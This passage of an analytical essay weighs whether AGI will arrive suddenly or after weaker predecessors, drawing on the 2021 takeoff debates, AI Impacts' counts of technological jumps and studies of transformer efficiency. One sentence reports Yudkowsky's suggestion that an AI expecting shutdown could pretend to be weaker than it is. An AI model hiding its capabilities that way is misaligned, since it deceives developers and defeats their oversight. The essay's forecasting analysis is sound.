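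Bensinger had suggested one such cause, the tractability of the world. If nature's principles were easy to understand and exploit, there would be many world-shaking breakthroughs, and AGI would probably be another. Our world looks less tractable than that. Ngo thought the idea had some merit and added that competition between innovators might also matter.

By 2025, Shah and colleagues had proposed a specific cause, which is that a busy field divides its work into many subproblems. The only thing their argument assumes about AI is that people are putting a lot of effort into it, so we can test the argument on other technologies that people tried hard to improve. It also helps with Bensinger's two universes, because the history of ships might show how often a large, busy field overlooks a much better algorithm or something equally good, even though it can't show whether such an algorithm exists.

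Shah imagined a set of 20 technologies in which only one, nuclear weapons, had made a sudden jump in something people cared about, which gave him a starting estimate of about 5% for a jump. Someone in 1800 using this estimate would put the chance at about 5% that the first bomb able to level a city would also destroy the Earth. If they then learned that the bomb depended on entirely new physics, they should raise the figure, though Shah would still give the reference class some weight. He also started from about 5% for AI, and saw no particular detail that should move him far from it.

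The figure was given as an example rather than a count. A reader who had looked through the histories of 50 technologies thought big jumps were much more common than the figure suggested. Shah replied that a jump around when AI reaches human level is a much narrower event than a jump at some point in a field's history.

He also thought Bensinger was asking too much by wanting facts that would justify believing in a long chain of predecessors. Suppose a random sentence generator produces the claim that Alice, a real person in the United States, has a fake skeleton hidden in her home. If you know nothing else about Alice, you can still give this a probability below 10% and bet accordingly against anyone equally ignorant. You couldn't support that estimate with any fact about Alice, only by pointing to other people who don't have fake skeletons. If you learn that she loves Halloween, you should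 raise your estimate a little. If she runs a haunted house every year, you should raise it a lot, and if you see the skeleton in her house, you can be practically certain.

The example shows that a forecaster can reasonably start from a base rate without any facts about the case itself. It doesn't show that 5% is the right starting point for AGI, because most people know much less about how many technologies advance in sudden jumps than about how many homes contain fake skeletons.

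### What one detail is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes it clearer what Shah and Bensinger disagreed about. The numbers here are illustrative. Let the prior probability of a jump to AGI be 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. Suppose researchers then find signs that general intelligence depends on a mechanism that current AI lacks. Suppose also that they would have a 50% chance of finding such signs if a jump were coming, and a 10% chance if it weren't. The signs are then five times likelier if a jump is coming, and

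P(jump | signs) = (0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.025 / 0.12 ≈ 21%

The same calculation is easier in odds. A prior of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying by five gives 5 to 19, or about 21%. With the prior held at 5%, the resulting probability depends only on the size of that factor.

| How many times likelier the evidence is if a jump is coming | Probability of a jump after seeing it |
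|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 21% |
| 20 | 51% |
| 171 | 90% |

In these terms, Shah thought that what was known about AI had a factor of not much more than one. Bensinger thought the same about evidence from ships and telescopes, but he thought that knowing the subject is general intelligence had a factor large enough to make the starting figure unimportant. So each could accept the formula and still dismiss most of the other's evidence.

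The table also shows how much evidence a confident forecaster needs. Going from 5% to 25% takes evidence that multiplies the odds by a little over six, while going from 5% to 90% takes a factor of 171. Bensinger said he wouldn't be confused by a critic who gave Yudkowsky's kind of world a 25% chance and thought Yudkowsky's apparent 90% was ridiculous. He was confused by the idea that someone could get down to 5% just by observing that machine learning is a fairly efficient field.

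Byrnes expects a jump but accepts that the base rate for jumps is low. In *Foom and Doom 1*, he tries to overcome that base rate with a specific detail, the undiscovered learning algorithm that he thinks the human cortex runs. To show that people can miss something valuable for a long time, he cites the Riemann hypothesis, which Riemann stated in 1859 and no one had proved by 2025, despite a million-dollar prize. He suggests that the proof might not be complicated. The hypothesis is a good example, but one example can't show how common long-unsolved problems like it are.

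A reader of *Foom and Doom 1* argued that real neurons are so strange that we might not recognize a familiar algorithm even if the cortex were running one. If so, we would be almost as likely to fail to understand the cortex if it contained no missing mechanism as if it did. Our failure would then be only weak evidence for such a mechanism, with a Bayes factor close to one.

### Ngo's three uses of history

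Ngo broadly agreed with Bensinger that facts about how AI thinks should count for more than historical examples, but thought Bensinger was underrating the examples. He said people might learn from them about similarities between domains, how much effort and insight inventions usually take, and how forecasters tend to go wrong.

Ngo found Bensinger's argument fairly persuasive about similarities between domains, although he thought there might be deep similarities that nobody understands yet. The laws of statistics, for example, apply to many fields. The rarity of great insights seemed to him more useful as evidence, because it makes a route to AGI that doesn't need one, if there is such a route, more likely than a route that does. And if people usually exaggerate the differences between old and new technologies, they may be doing the same with AGI.

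Bensinger replied that none of this would help someone in 1800 estimate the power of a nuclear explosion. Even if they knew that inventors would probably take the route that needed less insight, they still wouldn't know the yield. He said he would rather do the physics than set one suspected bias against another.

He seems right about bias. Shah and colleagues give two examples of predictions that erred in opposite directions. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear reactions as a source of energy days before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. In 1960 Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Correcting for both errors might leave a forecast roughly unchanged.

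Bensinger's reply about insight is less convincing, because the claim that slightly less general systems will precede AGI is partly about how researchers get there. If they can reach AGI through many modest improvements, they are more likely to build weaker versions along the way than if they need a single great idea. How inventors usually work is some evidence about which path researchers will take, even if it isn't evidence about how powerful the final system will be.

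It helps to distinguish these uses of history. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo complains that forecasters use the phrase "outside view" for all of them and more. The phrase originally meant reference class forecasting, which is counting how often something happened in a set of similar past cases. Kokotajlo says that people now also use it for loose analogies, intuitive corrections for bias, and priors based on gut feeling, which gives these methods an undeserved good reputation. By this standard, Ngo's similarities between domains are analogies, and his point about forecasters is a correction for bias. His point about insight could become reference class forecasting if somebody counted the cases.

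Choosing the reference class is a problem too. In an earlier online discussion, Yudkowsky said forecasting from a reference class works well when the forecaster has a dozen past cases that differ from the new one no more than from each other. Ships, telescopes and printing presses arguably pass this test for AI, but only because they have so little in common.

A narrower class isn't automatically better. A reader of *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* pointed out that machine learning isn't a single field. In 2021, supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, was far more mature than methods for learning to act in the world, so a small group could probably still make a big advance in those methods. If such an advance was also what existing systems needed to become AGI, a low rate of jumps for machine learning as a whole would have been misleading.

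### One miracle or two

Shulman replied to Bensinger's puzzle about ships and bridges that the record shows what the space of ideas is like. In the parts explored so far, with thousands or millions of people contributing, progress has come from so many ideas that individual surprises mostly average out, making the law of large numbers a good first approximation. Those parts include past computer science, so Shulman was not relying only on ships.

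This is why he called a leap without "crappier predecessors" a "separate, additional miracle" if it coincided with an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement. For illustration, if such leaps happened once every fifty years on average, independently of the explosion, the chance of one occurring in the same two-year period as the explosion's start would be about 4%.

Bensinger denied that they were independent, since he thought any AI general enough to count as AGI could also do AI research. He added that whenever people invent something, they go from not having it to having it. He expected the first AGI to have the impact of an AGI, just as the first word processor had the impact of a word processor. He found it odd to object that several enormous changes would have to happen at once, since an AI that couldn't do particle physics, pharmacology and electrical engineering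 wouldn't be called general.

This reply succeeds if AI becomes useful for research only by becoming general. If much narrower systems can speed up research, the explosion can begin before anyone has AGI, and a huge algorithmic leap would need a separate explanation. So Shulman and Bensinger were partly disagreeing about the order in which AI systems acquire abilities, which observers can check as the systems appear.

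Shulman also pointed out that AI was learning a lot of mathematics and language with far less compute than a human brain uses, and that it had passed human level in different fields over several decades. Bensinger accepted this as evidence for smoother progress. It was evidence about AI itself, which he had been asking for. He still didn't think anyone had built an early form of AGI.

### Start-ups and Steve Jobs

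Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the funder Open Philanthropy, worried that Bensinger's way of reasoning would make too many claims seem credible. He didn't see how he could give a probability of more than 5% to the kind of jump that Bensinger and Yudkowsky described without also giving more than 5% to a vast number of start-ups that claim to be about to revolutionize their industries. Their stories often sound plausible too, and their success also depends on facts about some physical domain. Karnofsky's example was Peter Thiel, who had made a great deal of money as an investor and had backed many companies with grand plans for physical technologies. Karnofsky thought none of these companies had come close to achieving their plans. SpaceX, which Thiel's fund backed in 2008, is arguably an exception.

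Bensinger could answer that start-ups have never taken over the world, whereas general intelligence has. Karnofsky partly agreed, and said he had good reasons to think AI might take over the world, which didn't apply to other technologies. Those are reasons to expect AI to have a large effect eventually, but they don't show that it will arrive suddenly, and the claim of sudden arrival is the one that resembles a start-up's pitch.

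Yudkowsky thought it was the gradualists' reasoning that proved too much. He had heard that Steve Jobs, the co-founder of Apple, tried to find a successor whose taste in design was 90% as good as his own, and failed even though he could offer almost any amount of money. Another founder had told Yudkowsky that he would pay $100 million for someone who could do 80% of what he did. Yudkowsky had also spent years writing essays to train people to do his kind of work, and judged that he had largely failed. He argued that because billions of humans share nearly the same design, a gradualist should expect to find near-equals of Jobs. If gradualism fails even there, he thought, it is a poor guide to AI projects, which are far fewer and more varied.

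Shulman said ordinary statistics explain the case. Jobs was an extreme draw from the distribution of chief executives, and people who are extreme in several ways at once get rarer very quickly with each added trait. If a job requires someone in the top thousandth of the population for each of three unrelated traits, only one person in a billion qualifies, or about eight in the world. Large markets then magnify small differences in ability, because good decisions are worth more in a bigger company. Shulman thought people should expect, from the same kinds of data, that the leading technology projects will be months to a few years ahead of their followers.

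Christiano didn't see why his view of technology committed him to any view about chief executives. He expected progress in a field to resemble past progress in that field, and pointed to the many boring years in batteries, solar panels and machine learning. Yudkowsky replied that a sceptic might suspect gradualists of deciding which cases count only after seeing how they turn out. That would be a serious fault, but Christiano's rule was clear enough to exclude the search for Steve Jobs's successor in advance, because replacing a chief executive is not technological progress.

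The evidence about Jobs was also weak. Yudkowsky was relying on his memory of what an acquaintance had told him, and Ngo noted that Apple's share price looked very healthy under Tim Cook. A commenter thought that another Jobs probably did exist, but would be hard to identify and would rather start a company than run somebody else's. Even if Yudkowsky's story is accurate, it mainly bears on whether a leading AI project will have close rivals. It has little bearing on predecessors, because Jobs's closest predecessor at any age was himself slightly earlier in life.

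A reader of *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* drew a more useful lesson from the example, which is that small differences in learning can compound. Two ten-year-olds might score 98% and 100% on the same tests, but the second is slightly more curious and productive, reads more and better books, and learns how to learn. By the end of university, the gap between them is enormous. If AI systems can compound their own learning in this way, a small improvement in design could produce a very large improvement in ability, without any secret algorithm.

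### "Totally new physics"

A jump of that kind would be a threshold effect, which Shah and colleagues find the most compelling argument for future discontinuities. They suggest, for example, that a certain level of coherence in reasoning might unlock many abilities at once. They still expect the effect to be small, because other technologies also have thresholds but rarely progress discontinuously. Bensinger's argument about ships doesn't quite address this base rate, because the past cases already include the thresholds that are supposed to make AI special. The base rate would be less reassuring if the threshold for general intelligence were much larger than the thresholds in those cases.

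Shah thought most of the disagreement in 2021 was instead about whether AGI involves anything like "totally new physics". Nobody would expect anything special to happen the first time an ordinary bomb was big enough to demolish a football stadium. A nuclear bomb is different because it relies on new physics. By the end of their exchange, Shah agreed with Bensinger that the history of technology would be much less useful as evidence if AGI were like the nuclear bomb. He guessed that it wasn't, and was more confident of this if AGI was coming soon. Bensinger allowed that the analogy might fail, since people might be able to see that current systems were basically scaled-down humans.

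Bensinger didn't like the comparison with mysterious new physics, because he was reasoning from something familiar, the human mind. He preferred to compare AGI to a bomb that uses processes like those in the Sun. Shah replied that someone in 1800 might think the Sun was a very big fire, and so expect future bombs to be bigger versions of existing ones. He argued that this person should expect something new only if they knew the Sun couldn't be an ordinary fire.

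Commenters on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* noted that neither chemical burning nor gravitational collapse could have powered the Sun for long enough. Later in the nineteenth century, physicists calculated the Sun's maximum age on the assumption that gravitational collapse powered it, and geologists found rocks that were older. People could therefore have known that the Sun had some other source of energy before they had any idea what it was. Nobody in the 2021 debate had a comparable argument about the brain. Such an argument would have to show that no feasible amount of training could get a neural network to do what a brain does, and Shah saw no reason to think brains and neural networks were different kinds of thing.

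## The record of past technologies and of AI research

Besides Shah's illustrative 5%, gradualists have an explanation of why large jumps should be rare. They can also draw on studies that count jumps in past technologies and measure the size of individual advances in AI.

### The slightly worse version

Christiano explained this in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, which Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes. If people can build something impressive this year, they could probably have built a slightly less impressive version last year, and that version would have been impressive too. A worse version is usually easier to work out, so if many people want the thing and the worse version is almost as good, somebody will make the worse version first. By the same reasoning, Christiano expected AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that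 is great at it.

He put the conclusion in terms of world output, which was doubling about every 25 years. He expected it to double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year, but gave a faster transition about a one-in-three chance.

Christiano's argument explains why a field produces prototypes at all. Shah and colleagues add a reason for the steps between them to be small, which is that bottlenecks elsewhere hold back a leap on one subproblem, or other contributions average it out. How well the averaging works depends on how independent the contributions are. Suppose a field's yearly progress is the sum of 100 equal contributions, each of which typically varies by 50% from its average. If they are independent, the total varies by only 5%. If each pair has a correlation of 0.2, the total varies by

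50% × √(0.2 + 0.8/100) ≈ 23%

and adding more contributors hardly lowers it. Shah and colleagues claim only partial independence. A new network design that everyone adopts would raise many contributions at once, so averaging gives less protection against that kind of surprise than against a lucky result on one subproblem.

Yudkowsky accepted that slightly worse versions exist. An hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical in Chicago, there was a reactor that was almost critical. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but these were not aircraft that flew 80% slower than the Flyer. He argued that an AI system could contain 19 of the 20 ideas its successor needs and still have far less than 95% of its ability. He also pointed out that no cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He concluded that people will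 always be able to find a predecessor in hindsight, but that it may not have mattered.

The reactor doesn't meet one of Christiano's own conditions, that a slightly worse version be almost as good, because a reactor just short of critical is much less useful than a critical one. So the disagreement is partly about how often this condition holds. Christiano thinks it holds for most things that people try hard to build.

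Yudkowsky also gave reasons why useful predecessors might have little visible effect. Regulators could keep self-driving cars off the roads for years after the technology worked. An AI that expected its developers to shut it down could pretend to be weaker than it was. Either would hide a chain of systems from someone watching economic output.

Astral Codex Ten notes that Yudkowsky and Christiano kept returning to favourite examples. Yudkowsky's included Bitcoin, nuclear weapons and AlphaGo, while Christiano's included computers, ships and chess programs. Each man chose cases that fit his view, so neither list can show how common its pattern is.

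### Counting the jumps

The research group AI Impacts tried to collect such cases more systematically. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in 21 areas of technology.

According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced suddenly. They asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google Images for abrupt graphs. They then looked for data on measures that the technology might have affected. For each new data point, they calculated the size of the jump as

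(new value − last value) / (past progress per year) − (years since the last value)

For example, suppose a measure has been rising by two units a year, and its last known value, five years ago, was 600. A new invention takes it to 800. At the old rate, the extra 200 units would have taken 100 years. Five of those years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. When a trend looked exponential, the researchers used its growth rate instead of a fixed yearly increase.

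The researchers found 88 jumps of more than ten years, including 39 of more than a hundred. These came from 63 events, since one invention can affect several trends. But many of the trends were so noisy or had so few data points that a large departure from the best guess was unsurprising. The researchers therefore judged case by case whether each jump was a clear break from the past, and called the clear breaks "robust". Ten events produced a robust jump of more than a hundred years, and another five produced a robust jump of between ten and a hundred years.

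| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
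| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
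| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Some discontinuities in past technological progress had little practical effect. Katja Grace (2020) recounts in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but never filled its holds and lost money for years. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from 75 miles away, was only accurate enough to hit something the size of a city. The first transatlantic cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for any message over about 1,400 words, and the cable failed after about a month.

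In each of these cases, engineers pushed one feature far ahead of the others. AI Impacts found that this was common. The 16 trends in product features, such as the size of ships, averaged two jumps of over a hundred years per trend, including the less robust jumps. The six trends that measured how well a product did its main job had none. This is what we would expect if Christiano's argument is right, since people usually try to improve how well a product does its job rather than a single feature. But six trends are few, and the early data are poor. For example, two obscure eighteenth-century cotton gins look like jumps of over a thousand years in how much cotton a worker could clean in a day, perhaps only because records of earlier machines are missing.

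For most of AI's history, researchers tried to make programs good at particular tasks, and any generality was a side effect. Large companies now work on generality directly. If Christiano is right that jumps are rarer in things people work hard to improve, generality should have jumped more often in the earlier period than it will from now on.

### Jumps that had predecessors

A machine can beat a record by a wide margin and still have close predecessors. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across the Atlantic at about four times the speed of the fastest passenger liner, but people had been improving aeroplanes for 16 years by then. Grace notes that the Wright Flyer could reach about 30 miles an hour in 1903, roughly the speed of the fastest liner in 1909. If it had been able to fly 1,600 miles without stopping, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. It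 couldn't, so the transatlantic record reflected all the later improvements in speed at once, when an aeroplane finally had enough range.

This is a threshold effect at the end of a long chain. The missile of 1957 was similar, because a ballistic missile must go extremely fast to cross an ocean. Military rockets had existed for years, but they couldn't affect the transatlantic record until they had the range. Grace argues that someone watching the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump. A forecaster who looked at successive aeroplanes or rockets would say the gradual-predecessor claim held in both cases, while one who looked only at transatlantic records would say it failed.

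The flight also shows a weakness in the argument from bottlenecks. A bottleneck stops progress elsewhere from having much effect, but that progress can still accumulate until somebody removes the bottleneck. If memory, say, were the last thing keeping AI systems from doing most jobs, fixing it could make years of progress in reasoning useful all at once. There would still have been a series of systems with better and better reasoning, and people could have studied them.

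Nuclear weapons fit Yudkowsky's view much better. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from roughly half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, and no series of weaker fission bombs came before them. Grace lists several possible reasons for this jump, including new physics, a sharp rise in spending, a chain reaction that needs a critical mass, and physicists understanding the possibility only after it was already worth a huge effort. AGI shares at least the heavy spending. Participants in the 2021 debate disagreed about whether it shares the others.

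Superconductors are an intermediate case. Physicists thought their theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a new kind of material that superconducted at roughly that limit, which was surprising given the theory but not far above the trend in record temperatures. The following year, a related material superconducted above 90 kelvin. So a similar material did precede the jump to 90 kelvin, but only by a year.

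Progress also sped up after the jump, with the record temperature rising by 5.7 kelvin a year instead of 0.41. Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She called this a quick observation that needed checking. If the pattern holds for AI, a jump well short of AGI would be a reason to expect the remaining steps to come faster.

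### From a count to a probability

AI Impacts' data give several different rates for robust jumps of more than a hundred years.

| What one counts | Rate |
|---|---|
| Trends that had at least one such jump | 32% |
| Share of a trend's total progress that came from such jumps, on average | 14% |
| New data points that were such a jump, on average | 1.4% |
| Jumps per trend per year, on average | 0.1% |

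Neither the first figure nor the last is a good estimate of the chance of a jump shortly before AGI. The last would give a chance of about 0.3% for the three years before AGI, but the yearly rate is low partly because some of the trends cover many centuries in which little happened. The first includes jumps far from the level of interest, as Shah pointed out.

The share of progress that came in jumps is more useful here. Suppose AGI is a certain level on a scale of general ability, and nothing is known about where jumps on that scale fall. The chance that developers pass that level in a jump, rather than by small steps, is then the share of the scale that jumps cover. On AI Impacts' figures, that share is about 14%, or 16% if progress is measured in logarithms. This is higher than Shah's 5%, but a large jump is still less likely than small steps.

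Even 14% is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers were looking for jumps. AI Impacts treats its figures as something like an upper bound. Nuño Sempere tried to choose 50 technologies without that bias and estimated that 24% of them had a large jump, which is not much lower than AI Impacts' 32%. Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, partly because her group had come across many where it wasn't especially looking for them.

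The method can also miss jumps that matter for the gradual-predecessor claim. If a measure doesn't change for a century and then makes a century's worth of progress in one step, the formula gives a jump of zero years, even though the new machine would be far ahead of the one before it. The researchers also set aside any data point with fewer than two earlier ones, since there was no trend to compare it with.

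The size of a jump also depends heavily on the curve used to measure it. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship size was growing exponentially. But the growth of the Royal Navy's largest ships had been closer to a hyperbola, a curve that approaches infinity at a finite date, in this case in the late 1860s. By that measure, the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead. People who expect AI to speed up its own development are predicting a curve of this kind, so two forecasters with the same data could disagree about whether a future model was a jump.

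A count like this can show how often technologies jump, but not whether AGI will be one of the exceptions. Someone with all of these data up to 1944 would have needed to know about fission to predict that explosives were about to jump.

### Starting from zero

AI Impacts also excludes cases in which a measure rises from zero, which its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* treats as common but uninteresting. For example, when a company made the first Xootr scooter, the number of Xootr scooters in the world went from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress.

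Leaving them out could beg the question, though, if AGI is the first system to have some important ability and has a lot of it from the start, perhaps enough to change the world. AI Impacts calls this "starting high". The first aeroplane, for example, was 40 feet wide, and nobody had reached that width gradually, starting with aircraft slightly larger than an albatross.

AI Impacts answers that if a new ability matters, it should also cause a jump in some broader measure that people were already improving. For example, an AGI that could revolutionize the economy would suddenly raise people's ability to turn resources into profit. The first transatlantic telegraph cable introduced a new ability, but it also greatly increased the speed of sending messages across the Atlantic, which people were already improving, so it appears among the ten large jumps. If this argument is right, the base rate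 already includes the important cases in which a new ability started at a high level.

This is a good answer for inventions that people can use immediately. It is weaker for AGI if companies adopt it slowly, since profits might then barely change at first. AI Impacts acknowledges that it may not have looked properly at very broad measures.

A related argument is that an AI's skills may be uneven, so the first AI to match humans at everything could be far better than them at most things. For example, a car must be good enough at every part of driving to replace a human driver, and by then it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles. AI Impacts replies that people usually combine new technology with human work before the technology can replace them, as drivers already do with computer navigation. But this doesn't work for every skill, because a person who is still steering can't do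 so at a computer's speed.

The argument from payoff thresholds is that smooth technical progress can produce a sudden change in value. Boats may improve gradually, but at some point one can reach the next island. AI Impacts responds with a hypothetical example about guns. Suppose a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets went faster than 500 metres a second, and existing guns reached only 100. Manufacturers would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to pass the threshold. The buyer would then get a much better gun at a much higher price, so value for money would hardly jump. Nuclear weapons seem to fit this pattern, since they were far more powerful for their weight but not clearly cheaper for the same explosive power.

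This answer gives little support to the gradual-predecessor claim, which is about what systems can do, not how much ability a dollar buys. In the example, the speed of guns may still jump, as AI Impacts acknowledges. Similarly, a company that expected most of the profit to come at AGI would have a reason to spend heavily on reaching it and skip the systems in between. The answer also assumes that manufacturers know where the threshold is. If AI developers don't, they can't adjust their spending to it, and the first to cross it could make an unexpectedly large profit.

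The group had begun collecting these arguments by February 2018, when Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, asked readers for more. She didn't find any of them very compelling, but thought she was probably missing something, because many people who had considered the subject disagreed. AI Impacts thought at the time that the arguments didn't raise the chance of a jump much above an "extremely low" base rate. It had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years by then. The later count of 63 events makes "extremely low" hard to defend, although most of those events are not robust.

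### AI's own record

Only two of AI Impacts' 38 trends concern AI. The rating of the best chess program rose smoothly between 1984 and 2018, and even the most striking point, in 2008, was only about four years ahead of the trend. AlexNet's success in image recognition was less than ten years ahead of the trend, but AI Impacts had only two years of earlier results to compare it with.

Neither trend measures generality. AlphaZero might have been a jump in how many games one system could play well, but AI Impacts hadn't investigated this. It said that such a jump would be a reason to expect more only if people had already been trying to improve on that measure.

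Hanson has used citations to judge how "lumpy" research is, meaning how much of a field's progress comes from a few large advances. Once he adjusts for how often the average paper in each field is cited, the distribution of citations looks much the same across fields. He concludes that AI research is probably no lumpier than other research. This is weak evidence about the size of advances, since a paper with ten times as many citations as another doesn't necessarily contain an idea ten times as powerful.

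Grace measured progress more directly in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), which covered areas such as game playing, factoring large numbers and machine learning. Better algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as better hardware, mostly through small improvements that formed a fairly smooth curve. Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson's *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021) found a much less even pattern across 113 families of algorithms, each a set of methods for solving one problem. About half had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved so much that people could use them in entirely new ways.

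The two results are compatible. A program that plays chess or solves equations combines many algorithms with a lot of engineering, so a breakthrough in one algorithm may improve the whole program only modestly. The important question for AGI is whether one component can account for most of the total improvement, and better evidence on this now exists for language models.

### The size of the transformer

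In a 2024 statistical study, Ho and colleagues estimated that language-model algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. That is a doubling every eight months, which looks like a steady stream of improvements.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which improvements were responsible for this progress. They trained small language models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same error. Most changes saved less than half the compute. Together, the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, made models 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the individual gains.

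They then trained both designs at a range of sizes. Most improvements were worth about the same multiple of compute at every size, but the transformer's advantage grew with size, from about 8-fold at a fairly high level of error to 29-fold at a lower one. Extending the curves gave an advantage of about 77-fold at the compute budgets of 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, and 352-fold at 2023 budgets.

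The other large gain came from dividing compute better between a bigger model and more data. Developers had been following a formula that favoured bigger models, until DeepMind's 2022 work on a model called Chinchilla showed that they should increase both equally. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this was worth a factor of 3.7 by 2023. All the smaller improvements they included came to 2.6, so the total is

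352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

Measured in logarithms, so that each doubling counts equally, the transformer accounts for 72% of this and the Chinchilla correction for 16%.

The extrapolation is long, since the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns, while GPT-3 had 175 billion. A small error in the slope for LSTMs would greatly change the result at 2023 budgets, and researchers might have found better ways to train large LSTMs if they had kept trying. Ho and colleagues' estimate is also about 6.5 times this total, and better data or many minor improvements might explain the difference. But even if minor improvements explained all of it, the transformer would account for about 59% of the logarithmic gain.

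Steady progress in efficiency can come mostly from one old idea. Gundlach and colleagues show this with a series of transformers that share a design but use more and more compute. Their efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with a slightly simpler transformer. A forecaster who extends the 63% trend is assuming that compute will keep growing, and perhaps that somebody will find another idea as important as the transformer.

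Developers have since made another large gain by training models to reason at length before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the gain was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute, though reasoning models also cost much more to run. Christiano had forecast that no new idea would help more than quadrupling the compute.

Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the compute behind notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, the gains convert into years as follows.

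| Advance | Gain, as a multiple of compute | Years of growth in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, at 2017 budgets | 77 | 3.1 |
| Transformer, at 2023 budgets | 352 | 4.2 |
| Reasoning training | 10 | 1.6 |
| Chinchilla correction, at 2023 budgets | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| Mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each word | 2 | 0.5 |

By this measure, even the transformer falls well short of AI Impacts' ten-year minimum. Its gain looks far larger when compared with other algorithmic improvements. The minor improvements add up to a factor of 2.6 over 11 years, or about 9% a year, and a 77-fold gain would take half a century at that pace. Both comparisons are legitimate, but the first is closer to what people mean by a jump in AI capabilities, because developers were increasing compute all along.

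The transformer's gain also came gradually. Its advantage over LSTMs was modest in small models and grew as developers built larger ones, so even a very large advance produced a series of incrementally better systems. This happened partly because researchers invented the transformer when they had relatively little compute. If they had invented it in 2023, with LSTMs still the best alternative, the first full-sized model could have gained the whole 352-fold advantage in one step.

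The same could happen with the next design of this kind. Gundlach and colleagues warn that such ideas may look unimpressive in small experiments and some might make small models worse. Researchers could then have a working predecessor for years without recognizing its importance, until someone trained a large version.

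## What the theory of computation and learning implies

Explosives jumped in power in 1945 partly because a nuclear chain reaction either sustains itself or dies out. If general intelligence is also all-or-nothing, the best system before AGI could be far less general than AGI, however steadily chips and algorithms improve. The ability to run any program is a precise example of an all-or-nothing ability in computer science, and some writers argue that general intelligence is like it.

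### Crossing into universality

A machine is Turing-complete if, given enough time and memory, it can carry out any computation that any other computer can. Ordinary programming languages have this property, but a pocket calculator doesn't, and adding a hundred buttons for special functions wouldn't change that.

A tiny change of rules can make the difference. An example comes from an endless row of cells, each full or empty, which all update at the same moment. Here are two sets of rules for them, with their standard names.

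| | Rule 108 | Rule 110 |
|---|---|---|
| An empty cell fills if | both its neighbours are full | its right-hand neighbour is full |
| A full cell empties if | both its neighbours are full | both its neighbours are full |

Under Rule 108, two empty cells side by side stay empty forever, so a finite pattern never spreads beyond the space it started in and eventually repeats. Under Rule 110, patterns grow, move and collide, and Matthew Cook proved in a 2004 paper that they can run any program given the right starting row. The two rules differ only for an empty cell with an empty cell on its left and a full one on its right.

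The physicist David Deutsch calls this kind of crossing a "jump to universality" in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. Roman numerals need new symbols for ever larger numbers, but ten digits can express any number if their value depends on their position. Charles Babbage's Difference Engine could only tabulate certain functions, while his later design, the Analytical Engine, could have run any program if he had built it with enough memory. Deutsch points out that people often made the decisive change for a limited purpose and got universality as a by-product. He thinks humans are universal in a further sense, because they can understand anything that can be explained, and he expects AI to reach that level in a jump from something much less powerful.

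Computers changed less dramatically after the jump to universality. ENIAC, an American computer completed in 1945, could run any program that fitted its small memory, at about 5,000 additions a second. With unlimited time and storage, it could have done anything today's computers can do. Today's computers are more useful almost entirely because of later gains in speed, memory and software. Strictly speaking, Turing completeness requires unlimited memory, which no physical machine has, so real computers differ only in how large a computation they can manage.

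### Ruthenis's threshold

In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), the AI safety writer Thane Ruthenis applies the analogy to AGI, arguing that "the general-intelligence property is binary". On this view, as with Turing completeness, a system that falls slightly short of general intelligence is far more limited than one that has it.

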